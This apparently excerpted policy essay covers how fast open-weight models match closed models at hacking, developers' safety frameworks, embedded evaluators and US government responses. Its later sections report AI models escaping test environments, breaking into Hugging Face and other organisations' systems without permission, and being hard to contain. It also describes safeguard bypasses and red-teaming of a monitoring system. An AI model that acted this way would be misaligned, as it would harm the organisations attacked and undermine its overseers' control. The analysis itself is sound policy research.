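Other developers often reach the same ability independently. Mythos Preview became good at hacking through general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every frontier developer is pursuing, so rivals did not need to copy it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. It did so in April, and according to a joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), four publicly released closed models had completed it by July.

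Open-weight release spreads an ability further in one day than any other route, because anyone can download the model and pass on copies.

A developer can also train its model on another model's outputs, which may transfer some abilities better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, whereas the leading US models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Nobody has confirmed this, and Moonshot may have put less effort into training the model to hack. If The Decoder's explanation is right, filters on a closed model slow down copying as well as misuse.

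Someone who stole a model's weights would gain its capabilities immediately. But a foreign intelligence service would probably keep stolen weights to itself, so a theft can give one dangerous attacker a capability without making it widely available.

Falling cost matters most once a capability is already available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on hacking tasks that two models solved every time. The closed model Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker with $500 could pay for 40 attempts with Claude or nearly 1,800 with DeepSeek. It takes longer before people can run a model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

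### Measuring the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. Among earlier flagship releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

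The lag at release is the more useful figure for defenders because it is the time they had before the open model arrived. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so vetted defenders may get a longer head start, as Glasswing's partners did when they received Mythos Preview two months before the public got Fable 5.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

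Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a hacking index on which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). This put the open-weight lag at six to seven months as of October, or four to six months counting only to 28 August, when GLM-5.3's weights became public. Some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
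|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, at release | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 175 for Amazon Ergo |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

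### One dangerous ability can have a different lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on the general index, but further behind in hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's weights were released. A hospital that planned around the general figure would therefore have expected this level of hacking ability to become widely available about three months before it did.

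The general lag can also overstate the lag in hacking ability. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, and found its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four in hacking. No fixed correction would convert the general lag into the hacking lag for both models.

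The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack. The second figure is more relevant to criminals who want a model to carry out a whole operation, although it comes from fewer tests.

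These hacking figures don't apply to biology, where the gap has at times been very small. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that when OpenAI prepared to publish gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge. The lag partly reflects what companies choose to publish, and a company with a frontier model could quickly end it by publishing that model.

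### Anthropic's forecast after six months

The forecast, read literally, covers 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027. The first open model in this class arrived well before then. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. That was less than three months after the forecast and less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

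*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic on 29 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), states that "those models have now arrived". It reports that GLM-5.3 was good at building complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a competitor or of its own forecast. GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos Preview on the index that Mantell and Stewart report, so "nearly Mythos-class" would have been more accurate in August. A government institute's tests removed the doubt in November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview.

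The evidence is thinner for the forecast's claim about "many other AI companies". OpenAI clearly qualifies, since GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on the same index in April and GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. Z.ai and Moonshot bring the total to three companies, two of which have published weights. Google's Gemini 4 is close to the frontier in general ability, but that is a poor guide to hacking ability. The first such models appeared sooner than Anthropic predicted, and its claim about "many" companies could still come true by June.

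Closed models have improved in the meantime. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, on a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. They broke into it in every completed run. If the current lag holds, an open model will be able to do this in the first half of 2027.

Anthropic also expected that attacks could become much more frequent, but it is too early to tell whether they have. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, first argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. Then came a wave of critical flaw disclosures in October, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding an exploit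 is only one step in an attack. Disclosures are also a bad measure of harm, since many come from defenders doing their job.

### What nine months of restriction leaves open

Suppose a developer restricts a flaw-finding model to vetted defenders for nine months. Important software contains 10,000 serious flaws that the model could find, and the defenders find 1,000 and repair 600 a month. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

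After nine months the defenders have found 9,000 of the 10,000 flaws and repaired 5,400. Attackers who now get an equally good model can look for the 4,600 unrepaired flaws, which are 46% of the total.

| Assumption changed | Found | Repaired | Still open when the ability spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 5,400 | 46% |
| Defenders find flaws twice as fast | 10,000 | 5,400 | 46% |
| Defenders repair 900 a month | 9,000 | 8,100 | 19% |
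| Restriction lasts five months | 5,000 | 3,000 | 70% |

Finding flaws faster does not help here, because repairs are the bottleneck. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws are what now hold defenders back. Z.ai and its partners found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects before GLM-5.3's launch, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals (2026)*. The assumed repair rate is probably much too high for volunteer projects, which repaired few of the flaws reported to them under Glasswing.

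A fix also doesn't protect users until they install it. If that takes a month, only eight months' worth of fixes are in place when the ability spreads, and 52% of the flaws are still open. Meanwhile, a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee describes how GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped. Software makers can shorten this delay by shipping fixes as soon as they publish them.

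### Before and after the weights are public

A developer that publishes weights has to get the decision right beforehand, and tests can reveal danger but cannot prove safety. Zhang argues that such developers should therefore specify the attackers they have in mind before they start testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The profile has six attributes:

- technical sophistication;
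- prior knowledge of the field;
- organisational capacity;
- operational infrastructure;
- money;
- the time available.

For example, a developer might profile a ransomware gang with competent programmers, rented servers, $50,000 and three months. Its testers would then have to remove the model's refusal training and spend about as much as the gang could. The same model might look harmless if the testers had assumed a beginner with $500 without saying so. Because the profile states the assumption, another evaluator can dispute it or test a different attacker. The profile does not determine how much risk is acceptable, which Zhang leaves to others, and a developer can still choose a conveniently weak attacker.

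If the tests go badly, the developer can delay the release, publish a smaller model or keep the weights private. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence (2026)* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. The delay is a good precedent, but it was very short. At the repair rate in the example above, two weeks would allow about 300 more repairs, while another three months would allow 1,800 and reduce the share still open from 46% to 28%.

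Moonshot went further and removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow (2026)*. This standard still lets an open model match the best closed one. An open model as good as Mythos 5 would greatly help attackers who could never get access to Mythos 5 itself.

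The options for controlling a model are much weaker after its release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai has acknowledged it cannot control how people modify or use the published model. Monitoring by companies that rent out computers still covers many users for now, because GLM-5.3 needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, at least 217 GB according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Defenders can use such models too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests for help.

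### What the lag means for each view

A developer that ties safeguards to a capability threshold can expect them to keep a hacking capability scarce for about five months, unless the developers that catch up adopt similar safeguards. Its framework would be more useful if it gave each restriction an expected expiry date and listed the repairs that defenders should finish by then.

Binding rules have limited reach, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and an American licence does not cover their release. The rules also have to start quickly. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not apply for 18 months, which is more than three times the present lag before restricted capabilities become widely available.

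Supporters of open models can argue that governments now learn from closed models, months in advance, what open ones will be able to do. This makes NTIA's plan to monitor first and restrict later more workable than it was in 2024, provided the government acts before a model's weights are public. The lack of an obvious catastrophe since August also supports their case, though three months is a short time to judge by.

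These figures most strongly support the case for preparing society, at least in hacking, where the ability spread faster than Anthropic expected. They also support spending on staff who can test and install updates, which would help most hospitals more than another flaw-finding model.

Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model still caught up with Mythos 5 in five months. One company's decision not to build such capabilities would therefore not keep hacking skill rare for long. A pause by all the leading American developers might do more if their followers learn from their outputs. The figures do not measure biological ability, so they give no reason to abandon restraint in biology.

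## Will developers keep to their own rules?

In the United States, restraint on AI's biological capabilities depends largely on companies keeping rules they wrote themselves. Under a frontier safety framework, the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result, and earns money if it decides the model can go on sale. This conflict of interest can affect the outcome even if the company is honest. Results near a threshold usually support more than one reading, and people who have spent a year building a model have good reason to prefer the one that lets them release it.

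Competition makes it more expensive for a developer to delay a release. Suppose two companies each need three more months to finish the safeguards for a new model, and either would lose $2 billion in sales if it waited while the other released. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. Both may prefer that, but each will probably release if it doubts that the other will wait. A promise to pause is therefore hardest to keep when a rival has a similar model almost ready.

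### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI checked the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion and calculated weighted averages. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

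Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%.

| Part of risk management | Highest score | Median | Score for copying the best provision on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging them | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
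| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column is more informative than the comparison with aviation, against which a young industry would be expected to score badly. A company could score three times the median by adopting what its competitors have already written. The gap is widest in governance, where banks and nuclear operators worked out the methods long ago. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

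The scores apply to companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Six other companies, including Zhipu AI, had promised frameworks but published none. Zhipu AI later released the weights of GLM-5.3. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

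### How the promises changed

Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic and other companies have since revised their promises several times.

| When | Company | Change | Reason given |
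|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced tests named in advance with an overall argument that a model is far enough from each threshold | The most accurate tests change too often |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Widespread misuse is likelier to follow a jailbreak than a theft |
| February to August 2025 | xAI | Dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards | No clear reason |
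| Framework version 2 to version 3 | Google DeepMind | Allowed itself to justify a release by how little risk it adds to competitors' models | No clear reason |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do | A lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Decided that steady progress does not meet its automated-research threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

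Some of these changes came at convenient times. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to apply it. xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the thresholds for cyber ability in the company's draft rules, and a month later it removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in the draft. Timing doesn't prove a motive, and a company learns most about a rule when it has to use it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is acting on what it learned or backing away from a commitment unless it explains the change, which Anthropic did at length and xAI did not.

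Developers had clauses about rivals before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic's previous policy let it lower its required safeguards if, because of a competitor without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic would add only a small amount of risk. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If two companies have such clauses, each can cite the other's release as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

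Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite besides competition. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade others that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful developers go ahead, has not yet happened.

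Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company to a mast. The new policy may well be a more honest description of what Anthropic would do under pressure. But Anthropic withdrew the old promise before it had held back any model at the higher levels it was written for.

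### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had its first serious test in late 2026. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. "Twice the rate" means as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. For example, if compute and methods each improved threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

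Anthropic stated in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

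METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it understated the acceleration and sounded more certain than the analysis behind it.

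Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it disclosed its next steps in filings for investors. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

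The rule worked in one respect, because the word "expect" allowed Anthropic to act without waiting for benchmarks, which show an acceleration only after the research that caused it. The declaration may still have come late. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted report.

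The number in the rule also mattered because outsiders could compare 1.97 with 2 and argue about the difference. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling as its example too, but now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A developer's judgement about whether that had happened would be much harder to dispute.

Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to do the extra security work, logging and review in its policy, but not to stop. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead is unlikely to apply while OpenAI is so close. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Investors knew about the decision, but the public could not check the forecasts for future models behind it because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from reporting them.

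### Employees who doubt that their models can be released

Two weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the debate inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem had a technical solution. Others wanted to stop training new models entirely, and several feared executives would choose profit over safety.

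OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

The sources were anonymous, so we cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree. If the companies are holding these models back for safety reasons, as the report suggests, their internal processes are achieving some of what they promised in their frameworks. In an earlier, less encouraging case, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

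### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of that *Times* report, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

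1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the other three layers.

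For several signatories this would be a real change. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had scored zero for internal audit in the SaferAI study, and OpenAI was the only one of the six with a well-documented risk committee on its board. But three of the four layers are inside the company, and the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

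### Evaluators inside the companies

The third layer depends on what the outsiders can see. Until recently, most of them tested a model through an API, much as a customer would. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving evaluators the same access that employees have to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers.

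The first trials were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

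Both companies have since made broader arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

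These terms improve on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal version of the August report when they assessed another part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, though it removed nothing.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Better access therefore made redaction more important. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. This is a fair concern about research methods, since publishing them could speed up the process the threshold is meant to flag, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage. METR could at least disclose that redactions existed and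 whether its conclusions depended on them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least quarterly. A developer could redact sensitive facts but not unfavourable findings, and would have to say publicly which recommendations it would follow. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and eventually to a government body. Government involvement matters because an evaluator can expose a broken promise but cannot stop a release. The proposal currently focuses on how companies control their own AI agents, so evaluators would need a wider remit to check safeguards against biological misuse.

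### Rules that begin at release

A company can use a model for months before selling it. Some employees want to keep the strongest models internal. If they succeed, some of those models will never be sold, which is the point at which many safety rules apply. Amos Toh (2026) argues in the Brennan Center brief *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models.

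Anthropic's policy only partly covers models used inside the company. When Anthropic releases a much more capable model, it must publish an analysis of chemical and biological risks as well as risks from misalignment and automated research. An internal model triggers an extra analysis only if it significantly increases the risk from misalignment or automated research, so a large jump in biological ability alone would not trigger one. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish, starting when it recognises the increased risk rather than when staff start using the model.

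The difference has a sensible basis, because the public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach. But a thief or a dishonest employee could still misuse it, and Anthropic's 2025 revision removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. A model can also cause harm with no human attacker, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

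California's law requires large developers' frameworks to cover internal use. The SAFE AI draft would go further by requiring that models be tested before internal use. Outside defenders can't use a model that a company keeps internal, so a company that does this for long should at least tell them what the model can find.

### Which promises have held

Companies have been best at keeping promises that set a specific task and are not too burdensome. Anthropic introduced its stricter biology protections in May 2025, and it credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. Such promises can still fail by accident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Regular reporting brought the gap to light, but so late that the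 episode also strengthens the case for outside testing.

There is much less evidence that a company would obey a rule requiring a long and expensive halt. Some of the most cautious decisions so far were voluntary. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public although its framework had no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will host evaluators but will not slow frontier development on its own.

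This record suggests that frameworks are useful for learning what companies know and intend, but can't be relied on to stop a profitable release. Laws can add some pressure. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. If delaying a release would lose a company $2 billion, it would take 2,000 maximum fines to equal that loss.

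## Can governments act in time?

A law can make it more expensive for a company to break a promise, but only once the law is in force. By then the company may be selling models that the law's drafters never saw. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily steer a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

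Legal scholars describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond. Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which comes from ignorance, the pacing problem remains even when everyone agrees on the danger, because a bill still has to pass, an agency has to hire staff, and companies need time to comply.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. In June 2026 Anthropic could still switch off Fable 5 worldwide three days after releasing it. Nobody can do that once a model's weights are published, so publication can move a model in a single day from the stage when too little is known about it to the stage when it is too late to control.

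### How fast the models are improving

METR's November 2026 estimate is the best available figure for the speed governments have to match. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation.

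The true figure could be quite different. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is also tentative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work outside the tests. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures, but it was likewise unclear how well this applied to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

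The uncertainty matters less to a legislature than it may seem. Suppose a rule takes 18 months to go from proposal to enforcement. The table shows how much progress developers would make in that time, measured in months at the old pace. METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

| Speed of progress | Progress made before the rule applies | Time allowed if the rule is to meet the same models as at the old pace |
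|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1.3 times | 23 months | 14 months |
| 2 times | 36 months | 9 months |
| 3 times | 54 months | 6 months |

Even at 1.3 times the old pace, legislators would have four months less to act. The estimate probably applies better to hacking, where a computer can check whether an exploit works, than to laboratory biology, where checking a result takes time and skill.

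Governments may also be slow to notice an acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, much of which the company redacted. That seems reasonable, since officials who set deadlines for new rules need to know how fast the models are changing, and a committee could read the material without publishing it.

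### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

The US response to models that are good at hacking is the best recent test of how quickly a government can act. President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints. By 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

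| Date | Event | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 21 May | Trump shelves a draft executive order | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| 3 August | A White House official confirms that the testing framework is final | 118 |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 180 |
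| 31 December | Six companies are due to have hired safety auditors | 268 |

The order nearly failed. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* says that for several days observers thought David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had killed it by lobbying. Trump signed a revised version 12 days after shelving the draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences between the versions, both in the part about testing models before release.

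Going from a new model to a finished framework in 118 days is very quick for a government. The Wassenaar members needed about four years to correct one control on intrusion software. But the 118 days were most of the time available, because anyone could download a comparable model, GLM-5.3, only 25 days after the framework was final. The framework would not have stopped that release, because GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, is Chinese.

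Trump could move this fast because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. For the same reason, the order is easy to change. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that a president can revise or repeal such an order at any time, so a voluntary scheme could become mandatory.

### How the order works

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process for testing new models:

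1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

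The 30 days come before even vetted companies receive the model. If those companies were then the only ones with access for two months, as Glasswing's partners were with Mythos Preview, the government would first see a model about three months before the public.

Another part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real, and help decide which patches to distribute first. This addresses the shortage of repairs more directly than testing, although a clearinghouse cannot supply the maintainers that volunteer projects lack. Under the order, CISA must also make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

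The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was alarmingly good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gives no role to CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, although the agencies must consult the director of NIST, which houses CAISI.

The order bars agencies from using its section on testing as authority to require licensing or approval before release, but it does not limit their other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to demand a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

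### A secret standard with one judge

The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides whether each model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining these jobs weakens the framework's credibility, because no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly designated a model, its developer might never learn why.

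The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models first. They have secure facilities and relevant staff, and restrictions on their outside work mean they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

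Those contracts also limit the assessors' independence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors. They would be well placed to catch technical errors but less willing to tell an important customer that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. A few experts with security clearances who report to Congress could better judge where the threshold should be.

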